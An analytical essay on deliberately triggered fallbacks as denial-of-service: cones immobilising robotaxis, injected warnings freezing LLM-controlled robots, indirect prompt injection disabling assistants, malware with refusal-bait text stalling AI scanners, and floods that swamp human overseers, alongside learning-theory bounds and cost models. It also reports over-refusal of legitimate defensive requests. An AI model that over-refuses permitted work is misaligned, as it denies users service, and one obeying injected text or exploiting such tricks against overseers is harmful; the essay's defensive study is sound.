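# Deliberately triggered fallbacks as denial-of-service attacks on cautious AI systems

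## What a fallback is and how someone can set it off on purpose

In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the hood disables a driverless taxi (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (Urban@UW, 2023) reports that the car stays frozen until someone removes the cone, and that dozens of these incidents occurred in San Francisco over a few months.

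Without breaking anything, the cone puts the car in a situation where the software cannot establish that driving on is safe, so the car does what its designers intended. This is a fallback, which is what a system does instead of its task when it judges that continuing may be unsafe. A vehicle stops or slows down, a chatbot refuses, a classifier gives no answer, or a software agent asks a person. A trigger is the object, signal, text or request that sets off the fallback. If continuing would have been safe, the fallback was a false one. False fallbacks happen by accident in any cautious system, but someone can also cause them deliberately to stop the system working, so that its caution denies service to the people who rely on it.

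### Abstaining, refusing and flagging the unfamiliar

Abstention is a classifier's or agent's choice to give no answer or to pass the decision to someone else. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an old and simple example, the spam filter SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, non-spam and "unsure". The paper's analysis groups "unsure" with non-spam because the user sees both. That is reasonable for mail, where an abstention means someone has to glance at a message, but it would not suit a driverless taxi, where abstaining means stopping in the road.

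Many systems abstain when an out-of-distribution detector flags an input as unlike the data the model was trained on. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analyses a very simple detector, which treats the training data as points in space, puts a sphere of fixed radius around their mean, and flags everything outside it as an anomaly. Because such a detector responds to how unusual an input is, not how dangerous, an adversary can trigger it with something odd but harmless. Better engineering cannot always fix this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, cites a proof that reliable detection is impossible where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

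The corresponding behaviour in language models is refusal, in which the model, or a filter around it, declines a request. Refusals, too, can depend on surface features. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people defending computer networks and found that prompts containing hacking vocabulary were refused 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, despite their defensive purpose. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more frequent. The paper calls this "safety-induced denial-of-service", although no attacker was involved. If wording alone can cause a refusal, an attacker who controls part of the wording can cause some refusals deliberately.

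An availability attack aims to stop a system from serving its users, rather than to make it give wrong results or leak secrets. Vassilev and colleagues define it as deliberate interference that disrupts "the ability of other users or processes" to get timely and reliable access to the service.

### Why designers choose caution

Missing a hazard usually does far more harm than stopping needlessly. Let *H* be the harm from driving into a real obstacle, *S* the harm from stopping for nothing, and *p* the car's estimated probability that the obstacle is real. The expected harm is *pH* from going on and (1 − *p*)*S* from stopping, so stopping is less harmful whenever *p* exceeds *S*/(*S* + *H*). If a collision is ten thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about one in ten thousand.

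A well-designed car falls back even when an obstacle is unlikely, because a collision would be so harmful, and an adversary can exploit this. Raising the car's estimated probability of an obstacle from practically zero to one in ten thousand is enough to trigger the fallback, and the worse the designer considers a collision, the smaller the increase needed.

The calculation also treats *S* as the loss from an occasional accidental misperception. An adversary can choose when and where the needless stops happen and how many cars stop at once, so the total loss can be much larger than *S* times the number of stops. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, while a row of them can close a street. In Barreno and colleagues' 2010 framework, the attacker's aim determines which error matters more, because attackers who want to get in benefit from missed intrusions, while those who want to shut the service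 down benefit from false alarms. A system that its designers tuned only to avoid misses has no defence against the second kind of attacker. It gives that attacker high leverage, which is the defender's loss from one false fallback divided by the resources the attacker used to cause it. KQED quoted an organiser of Safe Street Rebel making the same point about a car that had absorbed billions of dollars of investment "just being disabled by a common traffic cone".

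### Three routes to a fallback

One way to set off a fallback on purpose is to fake evidence of a hazard that does not exist, such as a phantom object in a sensor's data or a warning that nobody with authority gave. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studies spoken-style safety warnings injected into the input of a language model that controls a simulated robot. None of the defensive instructions added to the model's prompt reliably separated the injected warnings from legitimate ones. This is unsurprising, because the two can be identical as text. They differ in who is speaking and whether the warning is true, so a defence has to use information from elsewhere, such as a second sensor or proof of the speaker's identity.

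Someone can also trigger a fallback by staging a real condition that the system perceives correctly. Driverless taxis treat cones as marking ground they may not enter, and *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who uses cones to pen them in. Better sensors would not help, because the car already detects the cones but does not know why they are there.

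Staged conditions also make it somewhat harder to say what counts as a false fallback. If an adversary puts cones on an empty road with no roadworks, the car could have driven round them safely, so the stop was false. But if the adversary parks a car across the lane, driving on would mean a collision, so stopping is the right decision even though somebody engineered it. A system that never stopped without good reason would therefore still be open to this kind of denial of service. The remaining remedies are making the stop shorter or less disruptive, getting somebody to clear the obstruction, and legal measures.

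The remaining route is to overwhelm the people the system defers to. A system that asks a person when it is unsure depends on that person having time to answer. Driverless taxi companies, for example, employ remote staff who answer questions from cars that are unsure how to proceed, and a car whose question goes unanswered has to wait. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes how an attacker could disrupt this kind of oversight with floods of traffic. The attacker can swamp the computer system that helps overseers understand what the AI is doing or, if the overseers work remotely, swamp their network so that they can't intervene.

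An attacker can also leave the network alone and use a stream of false warnings to exhaust the overseers' attention. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* distinguishes three effects of a false warning: the robot freezes, needlessly calls a human operator, or gets stuck in a loop of acknowledging the warning and waiting. Freezing is the easiest to notice. Needless calls do a different kind of damage, because operators who get enough of them learn to ignore calls, including real ones. This consequence is argued rather than tested, since the experiments used a simulated controller and no human operators.

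### Whose service stops

How much a triggered fallback matters depends on who it affects. A person who types something alarming into a chatbot and gets a refusal has denied service only to themselves. This does little harm, and it hardly counts as an attack under the definition that Vassilev and colleagues use, which refers to "other users or processes". Google's bounty programme for flaws in its AI products makes a related distinction. SecurityWeek reports that the programme covers persistent denial of service, while complaints about content go to a reporting function inside the product. A refusal that someone provokes in their own conversation, and that disappears when they open a new one, would presumably not earn a bounty.

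The same refusal becomes denial of service when someone triggers it in another person's request or vehicle. With language models, the usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the model's own user. They collect demonstrations in which injected text leaves the model unable to give any useful output or forbids it to use a particular tool, such as web search. The user sees that the assistant has become unhelpful but may not know that the planted text caused it. The cone on the hood is similar because much of the disruption falls on the passenger and the drivers behind, who had no dealings with the protester.

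An attacker can also trigger a fallback in a system that checks something else. Some security teams now use language models to judge whether software packages are malicious. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, the security company JFrog describes a malicious package that opened with the sort of material models are trained to refuse. Attackers usually try to persuade such a scanner that a file is clean, but JFrog thinks this attacker wanted to stop the scanner from reaching any verdict.

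When a model refuses to judge a file, whether the attacker benefits depends on what the pipeline does next. If the pipeline lets the file through, the refusal has the same effect as a clean verdict, and the attacker has used an availability attack to get malware past the check. If it holds the file for a person to review, the attacker gains very little, except perhaps a way to fill that person's queue. According to Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the trick works against naive pipelines that rely on the model first, but conventional detection still catches the file.

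Most disputes about these attacks arise because people have different victims in mind. People who call an unnecessary refusal a minor annoyance, because the user can rephrase, are thinking of a person at a chat window. People who call refusals a security hole are usually thinking of an unattended agent or a scanner, where nobody is present to rephrase anything. Both can be right about the same model and the same trigger. Likewise, "when in doubt, refuse" is good advice for a model that has been asked for something dangerous but bad advice for a model whose job is to raise the alarm. A refusal is a trivial loss to an adversary who provoked it, but the network defenders in *Defensive Refusal Bias* were also refused their own requests, and for them the loss was real.

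### The origin in computer security

Security researchers met this problem in intrusion detection systems long before there were driverless taxis. These systems watch network traffic for signs of attack, traditionally by comparing it with signatures, which are rules describing hostile traffic. Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005) noted in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* that anyone who knows the signatures can generate traffic that matches them and so overload the system. Vendors responded by keeping their signatures secret.

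In 2006 Barreno and colleagues, computer scientists at Berkeley, asked the same question about systems that learn. They divided attacks into integrity attacks, which get hostile input classified as normal, and availability attacks, which cause so many false negatives or false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable. In their example of an availability attack, an adversary corrupts a detector's training data until it rejects legitimate web connections. The adversary may want the administrator to switch the detector off so that real intrusions can get through. The 2010 paper tied each category more closely to one kind of error, with integrity attacks working through false negatives and availability attacks usually through false positives. It also suggested a motive, that an unscrupulous merchant may want a competitor's customers blocked as intruders. The refusing scanner does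 not fit this pairing, because an availability attack on it produces a false negative.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) presents an availability attack on systems that write their own signatures to stop new worms quickly. One of these systems, Autograph, first looked for machines that behaved as if infected, for instance by scanning the network, and then derived blocking rules from the traffic those machines sent. In the attack, the adversary's machine scans the network until Autograph considers it infected, and then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to the chosen target. Autograph writes a rule against that traffic, which then blocks the target's real visitors. The attack is named after allergies, in which the immune system responds to something harmless. Vassilev and colleagues date the first data-poisoning attacks of any kind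 to 2006, in work on worm signatures.

All these attacks corrupt what the system learns, which can take many hostile data points. Barreno and colleagues calculated how many for their sphere detector, supposing that it retrains on whatever it has accepted and that the adversary keeps adding points at the sphere's edge, always on the same side. When the centre is the mean of *n* points, one more point at the edge shifts it by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius. Summed over *M* hostile points added to *N* honest ones, the shift is at most ln(1 + *M*/*N*) radii, so moving the centre by *D* radii takes at least *N*(e^*D* − 1) points. They were considering an integrity attack, which moves the sphere to cover a particular intrusion, but the formula also applies to an availability attack. To push the sphere completely off the region it used to accept, the adversary must move it two radii, which takes at least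 6.4 hostile points for every honest one, even if no new honest data comes in.

An attacker can set off a detector's alarm with a single odd input, without altering the detector. Yet in 2010 Barreno and colleagues found few attacks on availability that worked without influence over training. They gave a hypothetical example in which a system blocks any machine that sends intrusions, and an attacker forges intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine. They suspected that adversaries without influence over training had easier ways to deny service. The cone, the injected warning and the scanner's refusal all belong to this once uncommon class, since nobody touched the training data in any of them. The standard vocabulary does not yet reflect these attacks. In the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the index of availability attacks on predictive systems lists forms of poisoning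 and attacks that increase a model's energy use and response time, but has no entry for inputs that make a model abstain.

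## Theorems on how many abstentions an adversary can force

Learning theorists have proved exactly how many times an adversary can force a cautious learner to abstain in a simplified setting. In the usual set-up, the adversary chooses inputs and shows them to the learner one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an answer, such as "safe" or "harmful", or abstains, and is then told the right answer. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, called hypotheses, one of which is true, and strikes out any that a revealed answer contradicts. The adversary doesn't have to fix the true rule in advance, as long as at least one hypothesis still fits every answer so far.

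### When the learner may never be wrong

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study learners that may abstain but fail the whole run if they give one wrong answer. A learner's score is the largest number of abstentions that any sequence of inputs can force. One general method is to answer only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Each abstention then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with *N* hypotheses abstains at most *N* − 1 times.

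Sometimes the adversary can force all *N* − 1 abstentions. Suppose that exactly one of *N* items is harmful. The adversary shows the learner a harmless item. The learner can't determine whether the item is safe, so it abstains, and is then told that it was safe. The adversary repeats this with each of the other harmless items. The learner can identify the harmful item by elimination only after *N* − 1 abstentions, all of them false fallbacks.

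A learner that may be wrong once does far better by calling everything safe. It errs only when the harmful item appears, after which it knows the status of every item, and it never abstains. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use this example to show how many abstentions a ban on errors can force. However, the one error lets the harmful item through. That is a good trade if the item is a junk email, but few designers would accept it if the item is a pedestrian.

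The adversary in this example gets only one abstention per input, because somebody tells the learner the right answer whenever it abstains. The adversary therefore needs a fresh item each time. Without that feedback, it could get an abstention every time by repeating the same harmless item. A deployed system has this weakness if nobody checks whether its refusals were right.

The number of abstentions an adversary can force also depends on how much the learner can infer about other inputs from one revealed answer. In the one-harmful-item problem, finding out that one item is harmless gives the learner almost no information about the next. Li and colleagues describe a learner that has to state the distance from each input to an unknown point in the plane. There are infinitely many possible points, but three abstentions are enough because the three revealed distances determine the point.

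Their example of conjunctions looks much worse, but it shows that an adversary can force many abstentions without forcing many false ones. Suppose an input is safe only if it meets every one of a set of conditions on *n* yes-or-no features, and the learner doesn't know which conditions. Li and colleagues note that a learner that must never err can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) abstentions, which for 40 features is about a million. The adversary gets most of these by showing inputs that really are unsafe, where abstaining is correct. A learner that treats every doubtful input as unsafe is wrong at most *n* + 1 times, always about a safe input. The same argument limits the abstaining learner to *n* + 1 false fallbacks, or 41 in this case.

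### Trading errors for abstentions

Sayedi and colleagues worked out the trade-off between errors and abstentions for any finite set of *N* hypotheses. Their learner for one permitted error counts how many of the remaining hypotheses label each input "safe" and how many label it "harmful". If the smaller group has at least √*N* members, the learner abstains. The revealed answer then eliminates at least √*N* hypotheses, so this can happen at most √*N* times. If the smaller group has fewer than √*N* members, the learner predicts the majority label. If that label is wrong, fewer than √*N* hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish without further errors by abstaining at most √*N* more times.

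The total is 2√*N*, and adjusting the cut-off along the way lowers it to about √(2*N*). With *k* permitted errors, the bound becomes (*k* + 1)*N*^(1/(*k*+1)). The same arithmetic solves the egg-drop puzzle, where the task is to find the highest floor of an *N*-floor building from which an egg survives a fall, with *k* + 1 eggs to break.

These guarantees for the learner do not establish how much an adversary can force for a particular set of hypotheses. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) found the exact number in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. It extends the Littlestone dimension, the number of errors an adversary can force on a learner that never abstains. The paper represents the adversary's plan as a tree in which each node is an input and the branches show what to reveal next, depending on whether the learner errs or abstains. The extended dimension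 is the largest *m* for which some tree keeps the learner erring or abstaining for at least *m* rounds, as long as it makes no more than *k* errors. Zhang and Chaudhuri also give an algorithm that achieves this number, and no deterministic learner can do better.

Suppose the harmful values are those above some threshold, which lies at one of *N* known points. The adversary can then force exactly *t* rounds of error or abstention, where *t* is the largest number for which 1 + *t* + C(*t*, 2) + … + C(*t*, *k* + 1) is at most *N*. Here C(*t*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *t*. For a million possible thresholds, the formula gives the following values.

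| Errors permitted | Rounds of error or abstention that an adversary can force |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 19 | 19 |

The first permitted error removes more than 99.8 percent of the forced abstentions, and each later one removes far fewer. A designer can therefore gain a lot by finding even one kind of input on which an error is survivable, such as a test drive at walking pace.

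Permitting errors doesn't always help. If the set of possible items is infinite and up to *l* of them are harmful, an adversary can force unlimited abstentions from any learner that may make at most *l* − 1 errors. A learner that may make *l* errors can keep its errors and abstentions to at most *l* combined. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that randomising the answers doesn't help the learner limited to *l* − 1 errors. When the learner has to find a threshold that can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, no finite number of permitted errors limits the abstentions.

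These results give equal weight to every abstention, including those on inputs the adversary made up. They may therefore be less damning than they look for driverless cars and chatbots, even though these systems face an open-ended range of inputs and an unknown number of hazards.

### Charging only for abstentions on honest inputs

Several results count only abstentions on honest inputs, because a refusal that attackers provoke in their own chats does not harm anyone else.

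Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved such a guarantee for inputs that arrive in a batch. The learner trains a classifier on *n* clean labelled examples. Then *n* new inputs are drawn from the same distribution, and an adversary who knows the classifier, the algorithm and the true rule can replace any number of them with arbitrary inputs. The learner sees the altered batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer.

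The Rejectron algorithm searches for a rival classifier that agrees with the original on all the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects those inputs because the training data isn't enough to determine how to classify them, and it repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share. It needs the whole batch because an adversary who has found one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary on its own, but the algorithm can detect the cluster.

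With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the altered batch that the algorithm answers wrongly and the share of the original honest inputs that it would reject are both at most

√((2*d*/*n*) · log₂(2*n*)) + (1/*n*) · log₂(1/δ).

*d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds and grows as the rules become more flexible. With *d* = 10, the bound is about 6 percent for 100,000 examples and about 2 percent for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the square-root dependence on *d*/*n* in general. The bound holds only if *d* is finite, the true rule is among those the learner considers and does not change after training, and the training set includes enough honest examples.

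The limit on wrong answers covers the whole batch, including inputs the adversary altered, but the limit on false rejections covers only unaltered inputs, because Goldwasser and colleagues define a false rejection as the rejection of an unmodified input. The only limit on total rejections is the bound above plus the share of inputs the adversary altered. In the example with 100,000 inputs, if an adversary can tamper with 30 percent of honest users' inputs, the system may reject 36 percent of the batch without breaking its guarantee. The same problem arises in indirect prompt injection, where a user who makes a legitimate request gets a refusal that the theorem does not count as a false rejection.

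Some later work keeps the same accounting but lets inputs arrive in sequence. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert and may stop when their environment starts to behave differently from the one they trained in. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) returns to the one-at-a-time setting. In each round, the adversary either lets through an input from a fixed honest distribution or injects one of its own, and it must decide before seeing what the honest input would have been. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for abstaining on honest inputs, but not for abstaining on injected ones. It never finds out which inputs were injected, but it does receive the right answer each round.

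Continuous thresholds are easy to learn under this accounting, although the adversary could force endless abstentions under the stricter one. The learner tracks the highest value known to be safe and the lowest known to be harmful, and abstains only in the gap between them. Every injected input comes with its correct label, so it can only narrow the gap. An honest input falls in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier honest inputs on its side, which becomes rare as honest inputs accumulate. Over *T* rounds the learner makes no errors and abstains on at most about 2 log *T* honest inputs, or 28 in a million rounds.

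For other sets of rules, the result depends on whether the learner knows the honest distribution. If it does, Goel and colleagues prove that it can keep errors below *d*² log *T* and wrongful abstentions below 6*d*, however many inputs the adversary injects. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to about 3.5*d* log *T* errors and at most two expected wrongful abstentions. Their learner tracks a number measuring how much the surviving rules could still disagree about fresh honest inputs. It abstains when more than three-quarters of this uncertainty would remain whichever answer proved correct. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more, so an error always removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty. The learner hardly ever abstains on an honest input, because it is rare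 for both answers to leave that much uncertainty.

Keeping abstentions low means allowing errors. With *d* = 10 and a million rounds, the improved bound permits up to 480 errors. If a collision is ten thousand times as bad as a needless stop, 480 collisions are as bad as 4.8 million needless stops, so a car that refused to move in all million rounds would do better. An adversary may not be able to force all 480 errors, but the bound would not reassure a car designer. These theorems suit systems whose errors do little harm. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early, where a wrong prediction only wastes some computing.

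A learner that doesn't know the honest distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the total number of errors and wrongful abstentions must then grow at least as fast as √*T* for some sets of rules, even when *d* = 1. In their proof, the adversary divides the rounds into about √*T* blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs. It picks one block at random to be honest and fills the others with imitations. All the blocks look alike to the learner, and nothing it learns in one helps in the next. If it abstains, the chance the input was honest is about 1 in √*T*. If it answers before it has found the block's one unusual input, its chance of being wrong is similar. Either way, its expected loss is about 1/√*T* per round.

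Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee in this setting for every set of rules with finite VC dimension *d*. Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact shape of the trade-off between errors and wrongful abstentions. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep its errors over *T* rounds to the order of *T*^α if it accepts on the order of *dT*^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. For some sets of rules, no learner can do better. Balancing the two gives a total of about √(*dT*) errors and wrongful abstentions.

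This result describes growth rates. The proven lower bound is √(*dT*)/1024, which for *d* = 1 comes to about one error or wrongful abstention in a million rounds and about a thousand in a trillion. The result also assumes an oblivious adversary, one that fixes all its injections in advance, whereas real attackers can usually react to the learner. Against an adversary that reacts, Blanchard and colleagues get similar growth rates under an extra condition on the rules, but with much larger factors. For linear classifiers with ten features, the factor is tens of billions at a million rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale.

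The way these models count errors also hides some of the harm. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, a thesis that corrects some inaccuracies in the arguments of Goel and colleagues, that the learner never finds out how large its own abstention error is. An operator would have the same difficulty, because the logs show that the system abstained but not whether the input was honest. Edelman and Goel observe that an adversary gains little by using many injections to spoil one honest input, because this adds only one to the total. That is reasonable for an operator who cares about averages, but the person who submitted the input is still harmed.

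The most important assumption is that abstaining on an injected input does no harm. It holds for a chatbot refusing an attacker's own message. It fails for a taxi that stops because of a protester's cone, since the stop harms other people. It also fails if the injected input replaces one that an honest user would have sent. In both cases the learner could make no errors under the theorem's definition while serving nobody.

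### Agents that ask a mentor

Some agents, when in doubt, ask a person, called a mentor in the literature. The mentor's answer gives the abstaining learner the feedback it needs, and the question is whether the agent ever manages on its own.

In a 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter studied an idealised pessimistic agent, which keeps a set of possible models of the world and plans for the worst among the plausible ones. They proved that the probability that it defers to its mentor falls to zero over time, and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The result requires that the true world be among the models the agent started with. If an adversary behaves in a way that none of them describes, the result does not guarantee that deferrals will become rare.

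*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the requirement for a prior over possible worlds. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, and each action carries some chance of irreparable harm that the agent never observes. The paper assumes that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as good for similar inputs, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. The agent aims to be almost as safe as the mentor over *T* rounds while asking in a share of rounds that shrinks as *T* grows.

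In general this is impossible. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof resembles the one-harmful-item problem. It divides the possible inputs into small sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are enough of them to make disaster nearly certain. No adversary needs to pick the inputs, which are uniformly random and may even be known to the agent in advance, as long as the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn.

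Plaut and colleagues then show that questions do become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that an adversary can choose each input's distribution but cannot concentrate it too heavily on any region. Their algorithm mostly follows whichever policies have matched the mentor so far. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the current input is too far from every input on which the mentor chose the action it would take, a rule that works like an out-of-distribution detector.

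The guaranteed decline in how often the agent asks for help can be extremely slow. If *n* numbers describe each input, the bound on the number of questions in *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). With *n* = 1, halving the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks takes 64 times as many rounds, and with *n* = 10 it takes more than four trillion times as many. A real agent might need far fewer questions than this upper bound, but the bound does not show that an agent facing complicated situations will soon stop needing help.

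The bound also contains the greatest distance between any two inputs, raised to the power *n*. An adversary who can present strange situations can therefore make the agent ask more, and with *n* = 10, doubling that distance multiplies this part of the bound by 1,024. Each answer makes the agent ask less about similar inputs, so the adversary has to keep finding new kinds of strange input. If it can also choose inputs exactly, the smoothness condition fails and the VC guarantee no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough against such an adversary, although they show that it is for some classes. For a class with neither property, such as the one in their impossibility proof, the agent must either ask constantly or accept near-certain catastrophe.

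They also left open whether similar guarantees hold when an agent's actions change the situations it later faces and it has to earn reward as well as stay safe. A 2025 sequel by Plaut, Russell and others shows that they do, with the number of questions still growing more slowly than the number of rounds. The result again assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations and that the mentor's policy is learnable.

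All these bounds limit the total number of questions but not how many arrive together, and they assume that the mentor answers each one immediately. An adversary who confronts a thousand agents with something unfamiliar in the same minute may stay well within the total and still trigger more questions than a few human reviewers can answer.

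## Models of what a false fallback costs and who pays

Learning theorists usually count every false fallback equally, whether it delays one passenger by a minute or blocks a street for an hour. Designers who expect someone to exploit a machine's caution also need to know how much harm each fallback does, who suffers it, and how many false alarms would make the alarm no longer worth heeding.

### When to stop heeding an alarm

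Some simple arithmetic, with purely illustrative figures, helps here. Suppose a machine meets real hazards at a rate of *r* per hour and false alarms at a rate of *a* per hour, and can't distinguish between them. Each stop costs *C* and always averts the harm, while ignoring a real hazard costs *H*. Heeding every alarm then costs (*a* + *r*)*C* per hour, and ignoring them all costs *rH*. Stopping is the cheaper policy as long as

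*a* < *r*(*H*/*C* − 1).

For a driverless taxi that meets a real hazard once in 10,000 hours (*r* = 0.0001), with *H* = $1,000,000 and *C* = $50, the threshold is 0.0001 × 19,999, or about two false alarms an hour. At that rate, about 1 alarm in 20,000 is real, which is *C*/*H*.

Ignoring every alarm costs 0.0001 × $1,000,000, or $100 an hour. An operator who always chooses the cheaper policy therefore never loses more than that, however many false alarms an adversary causes. With no false alarms, the taxi would lose half a cent an hour on justified stops. The difference, *r*(*H* − *C*), is the value of the warning. An adversary can eliminate that value but can't do further damage to an operator who adapts.

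A defender who always stops doesn't have this protection. At ten false alarms an hour the taxi loses $500 an hour, and the loss grows with more alarms until the taxi is stopped all the time. If each stop lasts five minutes, the loss reaches its limit of $600 an hour at 12 stops.

The defender reaches the $100 cap by giving up the protection. An operator who ignores alarms loses $100 an hour on average, through a million-dollar accident every 10,000 hours. The operator mostly pays for stops, while a pedestrian pays for the accident. An operator who expects to bear only a tenth of *H* will find it cheaper to ignore alarms once there is about one false alarm every five hours, a tenth of the rate that would justify ignoring them if the pedestrian's loss were counted in full. Ignoring alarms would help an adversary who wants accidents rather than delays.

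The operator also has to know *r*. A single taxi would need more than a year of continuous driving to encounter a real hazard, so the operator can't tell from that taxi's log whether the alarm is still worth acting on. A fleet of a thousand taxis would encounter one every ten hours.

Companies sometimes switch off a fallback even when there is no adversary. Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian that year. Crash investigators wrote that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Hackaday infers that the car's laser sensor produced too many false positives. With emergency braking disabled, the safeguard was a human test driver, who braked less than a second after the impact.

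### Leverage

In the taxi example, a trigger that costs the adversary $1 has a leverage of 50 ($50/$1), and an adversary who spends $2 an hour can push the operator to the $100 cap. The table shows how this changes if the taxi recovers faster, if one trigger stops many taxis, or if the adversary risks a fine.

| Case | Operator's loss per trigger | Adversary's cost per trigger | Leverage | Adversary's hourly cost to reach the cap | Cap on hourly loss |
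|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $50 | $1 | 50 | $2 | $100 |
| Stops last one minute instead of five | $10 | $1 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| One trigger stops 100 taxis | $5,000 | $1 | 5,000 | $2 | $10,000 |
| 1 percent chance of a $1,000 fine | $50 | $11 | 4.5 | $22 | $100 |

Faster recovery makes it more expensive for the adversary to do the maximum damage, but it doesn't lower the cap. If it lets the operator tolerate ten false alarms an hour instead of two, the adversary has to spend five times as much to reach the cap. Slowing down instead of stopping has a similar effect if it still averts the harm, and so does requiring a second sensor to agree, because each trigger then costs more. To lower the cap itself, the operator has to reduce *rH*, for example by driving where hazards are rarer or slowly enough that a collision would do less harm.

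The third row is the most worrying because the attack might spread beyond a single machine. A traffic cone stops one car, but a forged signal or planted text might reach every machine that runs the same software, at no extra cost to the adversary.

Fines work only if somebody can catch the adversary. A person who walks up to a camera-covered taxi runs some risk of being caught, while someone who sends text from another country runs almost none. The expected fine also has to exceed what the stop is worth to the adversary, and a committed protester may value it at far more than $11.

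### What the cost of a stop leaves out

An operator would probably set *C* by adding up lost fares and staff time, leaving out losses to drivers stuck behind the taxi and to anyone waiting for an ambulance that can't get past. Suppose these losses raise the true cost of a stop to $500. The cap limits only the costs that the operator counts, so at 1.9 false alarms an hour, the operator still prefers to heed every alarm and believes it is losing $95 an hour, while the total loss is $950.

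The model also leaves out passengers. Someone in a halted taxi can't drive away from a threatening person outside, so a stop that the model counts as safe may put the passenger in danger.

The model also assumes that repeated alarms don't weaken the response, which is doubtful when the response depends on people. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) analyses a game between an authority that can order an evacuation and a person who decides whether to obey. The person leaves only if the probability that the threat is real, given the order, is at least *w*/((1 − *p*)*d*), where *w* is the cost of leaving, *d* is the harm from a real threat, and *p* is the chance of suffering that harm despite leaving. If leaving always prevents the harm, *p* is zero and the threshold is *w*/*d*, the same ratio as *C*/*H*.

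The authority also has a threshold for issuing an order, which rises as people become less likely to obey, because it bears the cost of issuing the order whether or not anyone leaves. False alarms can therefore make people ignore orders and make the authority reluctant to issue them. Rigos and colleagues recommend more accurate detection and announcing drills in advance. Their model assumes that players calculate probabilities perfectly and that false alarms come from an imperfect detector. A hoaxer who phones in bomb threats would further lower the probability that an order is genuine, and the authority may have no way to improve its detection of hoaxes.

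### Rationing attention

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an attacker who hides real attacks among feints, fake attacks meant to use up a human operator's attention. In the model, each new alert interrupts the inspection of the previous one, and an inspection that is too short often gives the wrong answer. The proposed defence highlights only every *m*-th alert and leaves the others unexamined.

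To see why this can help, suppose alerts arrive at random, one a minute on average, and an operator needs three minutes to judge one properly. An operator who turns to every new alert gets three uninterrupted minutes for only 5 percent of them. An operator who sees only every fifth alert gets enough time for 82 percent of those, or 16 percent of all alerts. An operator who sees only every tenth alert gets enough time for nearly all of those, but they make up just 10 percent of the total. Huang and Zhu likewise find in a numerical case study that some deliberate inattention gives the lowest risk. They modeled the operator mathematically, so the best value of *m* for real people is unknown.

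An attacker can exploit a defender who skips alerts on a predictable schedule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) models a defender who can investigate only a fixed number of alerts and chooses which types to look at first. The attacker knows the defender's policy and picks the attack with the best expected payoff. The defender catches an attack by investigating at least one of the alerts it raised.

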